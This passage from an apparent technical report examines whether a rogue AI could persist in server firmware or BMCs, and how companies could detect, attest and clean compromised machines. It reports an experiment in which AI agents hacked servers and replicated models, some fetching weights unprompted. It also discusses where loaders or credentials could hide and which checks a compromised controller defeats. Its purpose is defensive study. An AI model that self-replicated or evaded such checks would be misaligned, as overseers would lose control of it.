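The table applies the formula to a range of models, assuming 4 bits per parameter. The sizes of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The Qwen models are open-weight models from Alibaba, and Phi-3-mini is a small model from Microsoft.

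| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Size relative to a 32 MB flash chip | Size relative to 8 GB of BMC storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 43,750 times | 175 times |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | About 15,600 times | About 63 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 billion | 179 GB | About 5,600 times | About 22 times |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 61 GB | About 1,900 times | About 8 times |
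| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | About 420 times | 1.7 times |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1.9 GB | About 60 times | Fits |
| A very small model | 270 million | 135 MB | About 4 times | Fits |

The 32 MB figure is the flash that HPE lists for the BMC in its ProLiant DL110 Gen11 server, and the 8 GB is the extra storage chip on Intel's older board. Flash chips vary in size, but not by enough to matter. The boot firmware chip in Supermicro's *SuperServer E300-9A*, an older machine, holds 16 MB. A BMC module from Advantech (2025) has 128 MB, still slightly too small for the 270-million-parameter model.

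A blank 32 MB chip could hold 64 million parameters at 4 bits each, but these chips already contain the firmware that the machine or its BMC needs to start. An intruder who overwrote that firmware to make room would break the machine, and a technician would soon notice.

At 1.4 TB, the model is small by the standards of a data centre, which supports the claim in *The Closing Window* that frontier models are relatively small. It would fit on a 2 TB consumer drive. The eight data drives in a B300 server could hold 22 copies, and the server's GPUs could load one copy with about 0.9 TB of memory left over. The previous version, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has the same number of parameters, and its page lists a Dell server with B300 GPUs as compatible.

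### BMCs with more room

A BMC is a more plausible host than the boot firmware chip, but most BMCs have little memory or processing power. The one in HPE's server has 1 GB of memory, and Advantech's module has at most 2 GB. Advantech uses the AST2600, a common BMC chip with two small main cores and a third, simpler one, according to ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC*. The newer AST2700 has four main cores, according to ASPEED's *Server Management*.

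Some designs have more memory and storage. *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller board with 4 GB of memory, 16 GB of storage and 64 MB of flash. It also has four small processors that run neural networks to detect suspicious network traffic. The board follows a standard for plug-in server controllers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's NVL72 AI racks mostly follow the same standard, although their modules are slightly smaller.

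Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 88 times the Tahoe board's storage and 350 times its memory. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B would fit in the storage but need more than three times the board's memory. Phi-3-mini would fit in both.

So a well-equipped BMC has room for a small model, though no one has publicly reported malware that used a BMC this way. The DPUs in Eclypsium's demonstration can have much more memory than a BMC, so it makes sense for a company to treat a DPU as another small server after an incident.

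### How fast a model could run

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the weights it is using from memory. For a single stream of text, this sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from memory each second. Real systems run below this limit because they also do other work.

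Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only some of its weights for each token. Moonshot AI based it on a predecessor that divides most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and selects 16 for each token. 问舟 reports that the new model uses about 104 billion weights per token. At 4 bits per weight, the computer must read about 52 GB for each token. The rest of the 1.4 TB has to stay quickly accessible, because the next token may need different experts.

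Each GPU in a B300 server can read its memory at about 8 TB/s, so eight GPUs sharing the work evenly could read 64 TB/s. For a BMC, 25.6 GB/s is a generous estimate. *BASALISC* (2022), a design for an encryption accelerator, gives this figure for a full-width channel of DDR4, the type of memory many BMCs use, but BMCs typically have a narrower channel.

| Where the model reads its weights | Bandwidth | Upper limit on speed |
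|---|---|---|
| Memory of eight B300 GPUs | 64 TB/s | About 1,230 tokens a second |
| BMC memory, if it were large enough | 25.6 GB/s | One token every 2 seconds |
| Another machine, through the BMC's network port | 1 Gbit/s | One token every 7 minutes |

The middle row is hypothetical, since no documented BMC has anything like 1.4 TB of memory. A BMC without enough memory to hold the model would have to keep fetching weights from somewhere else. If it fetched them through its own network port, a 500-token answer would take nearly two and a half days.

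The BMC's processor would be another obstacle. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 208 billion operations per token. If each of the AST2600's two main cores managed 10 billion operations a second, which would be fast for a core of this kind, the arithmetic alone would take about 10 seconds per token. An agent that needed 100,000 tokens to finish a task would take about 12 days, even if memory were not a problem.

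A small model such as Phi-3-mini requires reading only 1.9 GB per token at 4 bits, so the same generous bandwidth would allow up to 13 tokens a second, although the processor would probably be slower than that. A small model on a well-equipped BMC would be slow but not absurdly slow, and its main limitation would be how little it could do.

### How long the weights take to move

If the weights cannot stay in firmware, a surviving loader would have to get them from somewhere else. The transfer would take at least their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second.

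Supermicro lists 1 Gbit/s network ports for the BMCs in five generations of its motherboards, and HPE's server has one too. At that speed, transferring 500 GB would take about 67 minutes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits would take just over three hours.

AI servers have much faster connections for their main work. At 100 Gbit/s, the same 1.4 TB could arrive in under two minutes, if the storage at both ends could keep up. Even three hours is not much of a barrier to an intruder that nobody is looking for, so the size of the transfer does not make it impractical, though it may make it easy to detect.

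A loader on an AI company's server might not need to transfer anything over the network, because the weights may already be on the server's drives. If a technician wipes those drives, the company will probably copy the weights back when it returns the server to normal use.

### The hardware in the self-replication experiment

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, provides some of the best evidence about what a copy of a model needs in practice. Researchers at Palisade Research instructed AI agents to break into a server, install a model and its supporting software there, and start it. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

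| Model running the agent | Hardware for the copy | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100 GPUs | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 GPU | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 GPU | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 GPU | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Two H100 GPUs, for Qwen's weights | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two H100 GPUs, for Qwen's weights | 29 of 36 (81%) |

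All of these GPUs had 80 GB of memory. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. This shows they could set up a mid-sized model on someone else's machine. Copying themselves would be harder if their own weights are larger and better guarded.

The percentages exclude runs in which a model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate across all 124 was about 7%.

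The agents copied about 119 GB of weights for that model, close to the 122 GB that the formula gives for 122 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The copy needed two GPUs because the weights were too large for one 80 GB GPU. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, including about 16 minutes to move the weights if the connection ran at 1 Gbit/s.

Copying the weights did not guarantee a working model. Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights to the target in 32 of 37 runs but produced a working copy in only 6. Qwen3.6-27B produced one in 16 of the 27 runs in which it had copied the weights. The later Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 29 out of 35, so this obstacle may not last.

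In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It copied itself three times in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had provided all four machines, each with an 80 GB GPU.

The researchers also deliberately made the targets easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a web application firewall or an intrusion detection system. The targets stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent could break into a well-run company.

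The hardware requirements should carry over better, since a model needs about the same memory wherever it runs. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent could reach and break into. Renting the hardware cost only $1–2 an hour for an A100 and $5–8 for two H100s.

The copies were all ordinary files on a disk and data in a GPU's memory. None used firmware, so wiping the disk and restarting the machine would have removed them.

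### Whether small models change the answer

Small models are improving quickly, so a calculation based on today's largest model could become misleading. In the self-replication experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has the same number of parameters and did so in 25 of 31, a difference too large to be luck. The newer model also produced working copies in 4 of its 31 runs, while the older one produced none, but that difference could be luck.

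Qwen3.6-27B also did at least as well as a model more than four times its size. It needs less storage but reads more data, because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while the larger model uses about 10 billion. The smaller model would therefore run more slowly on hardware with limited bandwidth.

With these improvements, many more ordinary computers could run a capable model. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B's weights take up 13.5 GB, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. This strengthens the case for defenders to look for copies outside large data centres as well.

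It helps much less with fitting a model in the flash chip. To fit Qwen3.6-27B into an empty 32 MB chip, someone would have to compress it to about one bit for every 105 parameters. Alternatively, a model with 64 million parameters, about 420 times fewer, might eventually match it. That would take almost nine years if the size needed for a given level of ability halved every year, or about three years if it halved every four months. Nobody knows whether either rate could continue that long, and a file that small may be unable to hold enough information.

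A BMC's storage is a weaker barrier. The Tahoe board has 16 GB of storage, enough to hold some of the models that researchers have already used in replication tests. Memory and processing speed are the tighter limits on that board, and future BMCs may have more of both. Companies should check the specifications of the controllers they own instead of assuming that BMCs are too small.

Meanwhile, the largest models have grown. The biggest open-weight model in the table Liu and colleagues published in February 2026 had 1 trillion parameters. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 2.8 times as many. A rogue AI that depended on a very small model would probably be much less capable than the models a company could use to look for it.

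A model small enough to fit on a small chip would also be a different model. A system with trillions of parameters cannot shrink itself to that size by deleting most of them. It would have to train a smaller model or use an existing one, and that model might not behave the same way or pursue the same aims.

### Using a model that is already there

Malware does not need to bring a model if the victim's computer already has one. Clark's *Import AI 432* describes a 2025 prototype from the security company Dreadnode that used a model on the victim's own computer, with no remote server. The developer tested it on a gaming desktop with Phi-3-mini. The prototype completed one narrow task on Windows after the developer had written special tools for it and repeatedly refined its instructions.

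Even so, the developer thought the technique would work only on high-end workstations and Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers that come with a small model and a chip for running it. Clark points out that most computers have neither.

AI servers have far more powerful hardware than those PCs and often have a large model on their drives. The prototype shows that the size of a piece of malware can be a poor guide to the size of the model it uses. However, it did not involve firmware or an AI server, and the model did not act on its own initiative.

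### What could still fit

On these figures, a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro could not fit in one server's boot firmware or in any of the BMCs described here. A loader might still fit, since it could be as small as those in past firmware implants. It does not have to grow with the model it starts, so the trend towards larger models offers no protection against it.

A stored credential is even smaller, usually a few kilobytes at most. Someone who searched a server's chips only for large or unusual files would miss it.

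Both depend on things outside the chip, so a company can revoke the credential, restrict access to its own copies of the weights, and keep a suspect server away from its GPUs and network until someone has checked the firmware.

Restricting access to the weights works less well for a model that anyone can download. In the self-replication experiment, some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. A company would also have to block a suspect server's connection to sites that host the weights.

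## How anyone could show that a machine is clean

A company that suspects a loader in its firmware would rather inspect its hardware than replace every part that might contain one.

An inspection that finds no evidence of compromise shows little if it would have missed an implant anyway. Evidence of no compromise is stronger because it comes from a check that would have given a different result if an implant had been there.

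### Why a component's own report is not enough

An administrator who suspects that a BMC is infected cannot rely on the version number it reports, because the BMC's own firmware supplies that number and can falsify it, as iLOBleed did.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a fixed-length number calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different number. It can't show that a machine is clean if the suspect firmware calculates it. NVIDIA warns that intruders can use a compromised BMC to persist in ways that are "difficult or even impossible to detect".

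A useful check therefore depends on some part that the intruder could not have altered. Regenscheid makes this a requirement in his NIST guidelines, SP 800-193. Whatever detects tampering has to remain trustworthy after a successful attack on the firmware it checks, and programs in the operating system must not be able to interfere with it. The guidelines give manufacturers three duties:

- Protect: a device should accept only authentic firmware updates, with no other way to change its firmware unless someone is physically at the machine.
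- Detect: something trustworthy should check the device's code and important settings before the device uses them.
- Recover: the device should be able to restore an authentic copy, which the manufacturer has protected separately from the firmware in use.

Regenscheid calls a machine "resilient" if all its essential devices meet all three. This standard is demanding because a machine may contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with their own firmware. Some cannot check themselves and have to rely on another device.

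Settings are harder to check than code because owners change them for good reasons, so there is no single correct fingerprint to compare them with. The lasting BMC change that Moore's team found was to its settings and left the firmware itself unaltered.

Every check also ends at a root of trust that nothing else checks. As Regenscheid writes in defining the term, "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Manufacturers usually either make the root of trust impossible to change or verify every change before applying it.

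### Comparing firmware with the maker's copy

The easiest method is to read the firmware from within the running system. Microsoft (2020) described a scanner in its Defender security product that examines the flash chip and reports anomalies. An analyst can then compare anything suspicious with the manufacturer's original. Binarly (2022) did this with MoonBounce and found three altered routines in a component built for an MSI computer from 2014.

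Scanning a machine's firmware and comparing it with a genuine copy requires having such a copy. The scan also relies on the operating system and on the hardware and firmware that fetch the data, any of which an intruder may control. A scanner that reads only the boot firmware will miss an implant in a baseboard management controller (BMC) or a drive. MITRE says that malicious boot firmware "may be difficult to detect".

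Even so, scanners of this kind found LoJax and MoonBounce on victims' machines. Those implants evidently did not hide their code from the scanners, although a later one might.

A more reliable method is to switch the server off and read the chip with separate equipment, so that the suspect firmware plays no part in the reading. The technician then compares the contents with the manufacturer's copy, allowing for areas of the chip that hold settings, which can differ between clean machines. The technician still has to trust the reader, the computer attached to it and the manufacturer's copy.

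The main difficulty is the amount of work. According to Schneier on Security's *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process* (2023), the boot firmware's chip is soldered to the motherboard, which makes it hard to inspect. Other firmware is inside a processor or a drive, where an ordinary firmware reader may not reach it. If all 21 firmware entries for a B300 server were readable and each took ten minutes, checking 1,000 servers would take 3,500 hours.

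Checking a sample would save time but could easily miss a small number of implants. Suppose 10 servers out of 1,000 are infected. A technician who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 10. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the technician would have to read about 260. Reading from the outside therefore makes more sense for servers that other evidence already points to.

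### Measured boot, worked through

Measured boot lets a company check many servers without opening them. Secure Boot blocks programs that lack approval, whereas measured boot records what ran. Before each stage starts the next one, it calculates the next stage's fingerprint and adds it to a register in a security chip, usually a TPM. The chip combines the new fingerprint with the value already there:

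new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next stage)

H is a hash function. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, and only a restart clears it.

NVIDIA uses this method for the bootloaders and some boot settings in its GB200 NVL switch system, which connects the GPUs in an AI rack. The system's hash function, SHA-384, produces numbers more than a hundred digits long. The example below uses three-digit numbers and a much simpler rule, which multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new fingerprint and keeps the last three digits. In the example, an intruder has altered the bootloader, which changes its fingerprint from 583 to 584.

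| Stage recorded | Genuine fingerprint | Register | Fingerprint after tampering | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Boot firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Bootloader | 583 | 217 | 584 | 218 |
| Kernel | 907 | 634 | 907 | 665 |

The kernel is genuine in both cases, but the final values differ because the earlier change carries forward. The altered bootloader could record a false fingerprint for the kernel, but it cannot remove its own, which the boot firmware recorded before the bootloader ran. Another set of fingerprints that gives 634 is easy to find under the simple rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent with SHA-384.

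The company now uses remote attestation to get the result from the server reliably. Its checking computer sends the server a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The TPM signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a key that other parts of the server cannot read. The checking computer then runs three tests, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out for a closely related form of attestation: whether the signature is valid, whether the measurement matches a trusted reference and whether the nonce is fresh.

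In this example, the signature and nonce pass, but the value fails because it is 665 instead of the expected 634. The company therefore denies the server access to its network, credentials and model weights. Attestation has not stopped the server from starting, so denying access matters only if the company controls something the server needs.

This check is reliable only if something outside the boot firmware measures that firmware first. If altered boot firmware measures itself, it can record the fingerprint of the genuine version, and every later value will look correct.

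A match also shows only that the approved software loaded. That software may still be vulnerable. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) reports at least one high-severity flaw in 98% of the boot firmware released in 2025. The measurement is from start-up, so it would not reveal a later change in memory, such as the altered weights in Eclypsium's demonstration.

A machine can fail attestation for harmless reasons. NVIDIA warns that a legitimate repair, which permanently disables faulty memory channels, made some GPUs fail with older drivers. A company therefore needs to investigate a failure before destroying an expensive machine.

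### Separate chips, and what they cover on AI hardware

A separate root-of-trust chip can do the measuring, which avoids relying on the boot firmware. NVIDIA's GB200 switch system has such chips for the BMC, the boot firmware, the switch chips and a programmable logic chip. Each one measures the firmware of the component it protects and signs the result with its own key. Each protected component has two flash chips for its firmware, and the root-of-trust chip measures both, so tampering with a spare copy should also show up.

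The BMC collects these results and passes them to the company. A compromised BMC could withhold a result, but it could not forge a valid one because it does not have the signing keys. The company should send its own nonce with every request, since NVIDIA's system lets the BMC generate the nonce if the request does not include one.

Coverage of other AI hardware has grown, though it varies by component:

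| Hardware | What attestation covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 switch system | BMC, boot and switch firmware, bootloaders and some boot settings | What software does after start-up |
| H100 and B200 GPUs | GPU firmware and permanent hardware settings | The GPU driver in the server's operating system |
| Confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor | Software loaded at launch | Later changes that leave the launch record intact |
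| Recent NVIDIA network cards and DPUs | The device's identity, firmware and configuration | Misuse of a valid login |
| Consumer GPUs | Not covered by NVIDIA's data-centre attestation | Everything in the rows above |

The GPU row shows why a company has to combine reports. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver running on the server, so the processor's attestation has to cover it. Intel (2026) now offers a service that checks both attestations together for H100 and B200 GPUs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* argues more generally that protection has to extend from the processor to the accelerators because AI work moves between them.

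*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after attestation succeeds, so a failed check immediately blocks the session. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that consumer cards lack this protection. Attestation of this kind would therefore not help anyone inspect the gaming computers that a smaller rogue model might use.

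All of this requires trusting the manufacturer. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, NVIDIA both vouches for its network devices and supplies the reference values used to check them. If someone stole its signing keys or tampered with its release process, malicious firmware could come with a matching reference value.

A record made before delivery can help detect tampering in transit. In NIST's approach, the customer checks a new device against a signed record of its parts, then repeats the check periodically while the device is in use. A company that kept these records offline could compare its servers with them after an incident.

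Attestation also doesn't show what a GPU is being used for. A machine with an approved operating system and approved drivers could still be running an unapproved model.

### Signs of a running model

A large model is much harder to hide while it runs, because it fills memory, uses power and moves a lot of data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified AI workloads from nine ordinary GPU readings, taken once a second. The readings covered how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their method distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

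After an incident, a company could use the same readings more simply, by taking all assigned work off a group of GPUs and checking whether they go idle.

A check that a machine is clean should not rely on a single reading. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports that a simulated cryptocurrency miner drew 87.2 watts, twice the idle level, while the GPU's utilisation counter showed zero. These readings also come from software on the server, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that someone with full control of the server could forge or suppress them.

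An outside power probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

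Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the monitor only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson also found that a baseline can fail in two ways. If it omits a permitted task, the monitor raises an alarm whenever that task runs, so someone will notice the mistake. If hidden work was running while the verifier recorded the baseline, the monitor may treat that work as normal and raise no alarm. A company therefore needs a baseline from before the intrusion, or from a machine it has good reason to trust.

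These researchers were mainly trying to catch operators who secretly train models. A rogue AI may not need to train anything, because writing text and code is inference. Inference would stand out on a GPU that should be idle. But on a server that already runs AI for customers, an unauthorised copy would do similar work to the authorised one, and the accuracy figures above do not measure how well anyone could tell them apart.

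Monitoring a whole site from its power supply is less developed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its method on synthetic data because real measurements were unavailable.

A remote checker might also detect a model by the GPU memory it occupies. Monfared and colleagues propose a test in which the checker sets a task that runs quickly only if its data fits in the GPU's own memory. If other data is taking up the space, the answer comes back late. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would occupy about 1.4 TB of the 2.3 TB of GPU memory in a B300 server. By that logic, a task that needed 2 TB would not fit beside them, and the answer should be late. The researchers present such tests as indicators of use, not proof.

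Copying a model is harder to detect from power and temperature than running one. In the experiment with the simulated miner, copying data off the GPU barely affected either, but it did show up in the GPU's data transfer readings. A company therefore has to monitor data transfers separately from power.

Limits on outgoing traffic can provide firmer evidence. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB has left a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. That is less than 1% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at 4 bits. This holds even if nobody can recognise suspicious traffic, but the limit has to cover every route out. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

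A traffic limit is less useful against credentials and small models, and irrelevant to weights that anyone can download from a public site.

### Dormant files and loaders

Most of these signs disappear when the model stops running. A copy of the weights on a disk uses no GPU memory and adds almost nothing to the power bill, so someone has to search the disk to find it. A stored credential may leave no sign until someone uses it.

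A loader in firmware may run for only a moment each time the server starts, but if it tries to fetch something, equipment elsewhere on the network can record the attempt. A company could restart a suspect server on an isolated network and watch what it tries to contact. Seeing no attempts would be only weak evidence that the server is clean, because a loader might wait for months, as the NSA's implant in Syria did.

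If an outside probe confirmed that the GPUs had been idle for a month, that would be good evidence that no large model had been running on them, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether a loader was still in the firmware.

### How long known implants went unnoticed

| Implant | Earliest known sign | First public report | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group drive firmware | 2010 | 2015 | Kaspersky's analysis of the group's other malware |
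| CosmicStrand | End of 2016 | 2017 | Qihoo 360 found an early version, and Kaspersky later found more |
| LoJax | Early 2017, for its Windows program | 2018 | ESET searched its firmware scanner's records |
| iLOBleed | About 2020 | December 2021 | Amnpardaz examined HPE server controllers |
| MoonBounce | Spring 2021 | January 2022 | Kaspersky's firmware scanner flagged one machine |

The delays range from less than a year to about five years. CosmicStrand's could count as short or long, depending on whether it is measured to Qihoo 360's report or to Kaspersky's, five years later. The first public report did not quickly lead to the discovery of the remaining infections.

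Ordinary malware often helped investigators. ESET's *First Sednit UEFI rootkit unveiled* describes how the company studied LoJax programs found alongside Sednit's other tools and extracted the firmware module from the group's installation tool. ESET then searched its scanner's records and found the module on a victim's chip. With MoonBounce, Kaspersky found other malware on the same network that contacted the same servers. An AI company that finds a rogue agent's files on a disk should check the firmware too, and preserve the disk's contents as evidence before wiping it.

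The table can include only implants that somebody eventually found. Any that remain hidden would make the true delays longer, so five years is not an upper limit. In Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand sophisticated firmware rootkit allows durable persistence*, the researcher Ivan Kwiatkowski wondered what newer tools CosmicStrand's creators had made that nobody had yet discovered.

### What a clean result is worth

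| Check | What a clean result provides |
|---|---|
| Scanning firmware from the operating system | No evidence of compromise |
| Reading a chip with outside equipment | Evidence that this chip's code was unaltered at that moment |
| Measured boot with remote attestation | Evidence that approved software loaded, if the first measurement was honest |
| Separate root-of-trust chips | Evidence that the firmware they cover is approved, if the chips and the maker's keys are sound |
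| GPU readings from the server's own software | No evidence of a running model |
| Outside power probe | Evidence that no unfamiliar heavy work ran during the recording, if the baseline was sound |
| Complete record of outgoing traffic | Evidence that no file larger than the total left during that period |

The two results that provide only "no evidence" can still be useful if the check usually catches what it looks for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 servers have an implant, and a scanner finds 80 of them without any false alarms. Of the 920 servers that pass, 20 are infected, or about 2%, compared with 10% before the scan. If the scanner finds only 20 of the 100, then 80 of the 980 servers that pass are infected, or about 8%, so a pass changes little.

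Nobody knows which of these scanners is closer to a real one. To measure how many firmware implants a scanner misses, researchers would need a representative set of implants, but they have only the ones people have already found.

Using more than one check helps if the checks rely on different things. If two independent checks each miss 20% of implants, about 4% will get past both. Two scanners on the same operating system are not independent, because an implant that hides from the operating system could hide from both. An outside reading of the flash chip and a signed result from a separate root-of-trust chip have much less in common, though both may depend on the manufacturer's reference copy.

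## What clean-up has required when malware survived below the operating system

Any check can miss something, so an organisation that finds persistent malware has to decide how much doubt it will accept before using the equipment again. Three clean-ups show how others have decided: those of Barracuda's email gateways in 2023, Cisco's firewalls from 2025 onwards, and firewalls and routers infected with Cyclops Blink in 2022.

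All of these devices are appliances, self-contained machines that do one job and run their maker's software. An owner usually cannot install a scanner on one or choose a different operating system. Investigators confirmed altered start-up firmware only in the Cisco case. In the other two cases, the malware was in the appliance's system software, but owners had a similar problem because they could not count on the maker's update to remove it.

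### Barracuda's email gateways

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that scans incoming messages for spam and malware. In May 2023 the company discovered that intruders were exploiting a flaw in the part that screens attachments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Swift Replacement of Vulnerable ESG Appliances* dates the first attacks to October 2022. Barracuda patched the appliances remotely on 20 May and ran a script on the compromised ones the next day to cut off the intruders' access.

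On 6 June Barracuda told affected customers to replace their appliances immediately, "regardless of patch version level", as quoted by AusCERT, an Australian incident response organisation. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) repeated this advice nine days later. In August the FBI urged owners to isolate and replace every affected appliance, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868*.

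The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023) said that customers with updated, uncompromised devices only had to check with Barracuda that they were up to date, not replace them. Barracuda estimated that the attacks had affected about 5% of active appliances, according to Tech Newsday's *Barracuda asks customers to replace vulnerable Email Security Gateway* (2023). A researcher at the security company Rapid7 estimated that roughly 11,000 appliances were connected to the internet, which would mean about 550 were compromised.

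The patch did not necessarily remove what the intruders had already installed. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868* (2023) describes intrusions going back to at least November 2022, about six months before the patch.

Barracuda did not explain its decision in detail at the time. One guess, in a news report reposted on Vulners, was that the intruders had altered the firmware too deeply for a patch to repair. Mandiant, the security company Barracuda had hired to investigate, later gave a different account. It linked the intruders to China and found that they had changed their malware within days of the patch and added new ways to stay on selected appliances. One of these could survive in a backup of the appliance's settings, so restoring that backup to a new appliance might infect it too. Mandiant did not report an implant in a firmware chip.

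Barracuda therefore seems to have chosen replacement because it could not be confident that every compromised appliance was clean. It described its advice to replace them as a precaution and gave affected customers new appliances for free. The FBI called the patch ineffective and said it was still seeing intrusions, while Mandiant said that neither it nor Barracuda had found any appliance newly compromised through the flaw since the patch.

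### Cisco's firewalls

In May 2025, government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) firewalls. The intruders had turned off logging, interfered with administrators' commands and crashed devices to prevent diagnosis. On some firewalls, Cisco (2025) found that the intruders had also altered the start-up firmware, called ROMMON, so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco saw this only on older models made without Secure Boot.

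CISA responded with an emergency directive on 25 September. Claims Journal's *Hackers Hit Hundreds of Cisco Firewalls in US Government* (2025) reports that the directive covered hundreds of government firewalls, although its headline wrongly implies that intruders breached them all. An unnamed US official told Cybersecurity Dive that the campaign had compromised at least 10 organisations worldwide, and two officials said the victims included several federal agencies.

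CISA's *ED 25-03* gave civilian federal agencies one day to complete the most urgent work:

| Devices | What agencies had to do | Deadline in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASA hardware facing the public internet | Send CISA a copy of the device's memory | 26 September |
| Any of that hardware found to be compromised | Disconnect it from the network, leave it switched on and report it | Immediately |
| Uncompromised ASA hardware losing support by 30 September | Disconnect it permanently, or update it and justify keeping it | 30 September, or 26 September for the update |
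| Uncompromised ASA hardware supported until August 2026 | Update it | 26 September |
| Virtual ASAs, and Firepower firewalls running Cisco's Threat Defense software | Update them | 26 September |
| Every device covered by the order | Send CISA a full inventory | 2 October |

The instruction was to leave a compromised firewall switched on, because switching it off would have erased its memory and with it some of the evidence. Disconnecting the network cable contained the intruder and kept the evidence intact.

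Cisco's remedy for most of the older models was new software. When one of these firewalls started with the corrected version, the software checked the start-up firmware, removed the known alteration if it was there and restarted the device. Cisco also told owners to distrust all the settings on any firewall they suspected had been compromised. It recommended a factory reset, followed by new passwords, keys and certificates.

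In November, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) warned that several organisations believed they had updated their devices but had not reached the minimum safe version.

A more serious problem emerged in April 2026. The Record's news report *CISA* describes how CISA noticed suspicious connections on one federal agency's Firepower firewall, a newer model than those with altered start-up firmware. Intruders had installed malware called FIRESTARTER on it before 25 September 2025. The federal agency had since patched the flaws they exploited, but in March 2026 the intruders got back in without using those flaws again. They also used inactive federal accounts that nobody had removed.

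The September directive had required copies of memory from ASA hardware, but the infected firewall was a Firepower device running ASA software. Cisco had accurately reported in 2025 that it had found no evidence of successful attacks on its newer platforms, but at least one of those devices was already infected.

Cisco located FIRESTARTER in the base operating system beneath the firewall software on seven series of devices, not in the start-up firmware. It survived the updates of September 2025, and CISA (2026) warned that it could survive both patching and restarts. To remove it fully, Cisco recommended reimaging the device (erasing its software and installing a clean copy), then changing passwords, keys and certificates again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Cisco ASA and FTD devices* (2025), updated in May 2026, includes the same advice.

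Cisco found that FIRESTARTER survived commands to shut down, reboot or reload the firewall, but unplugging the power cord removed it. Cisco still preferred reimaging, because suddenly losing power could corrupt the disk.

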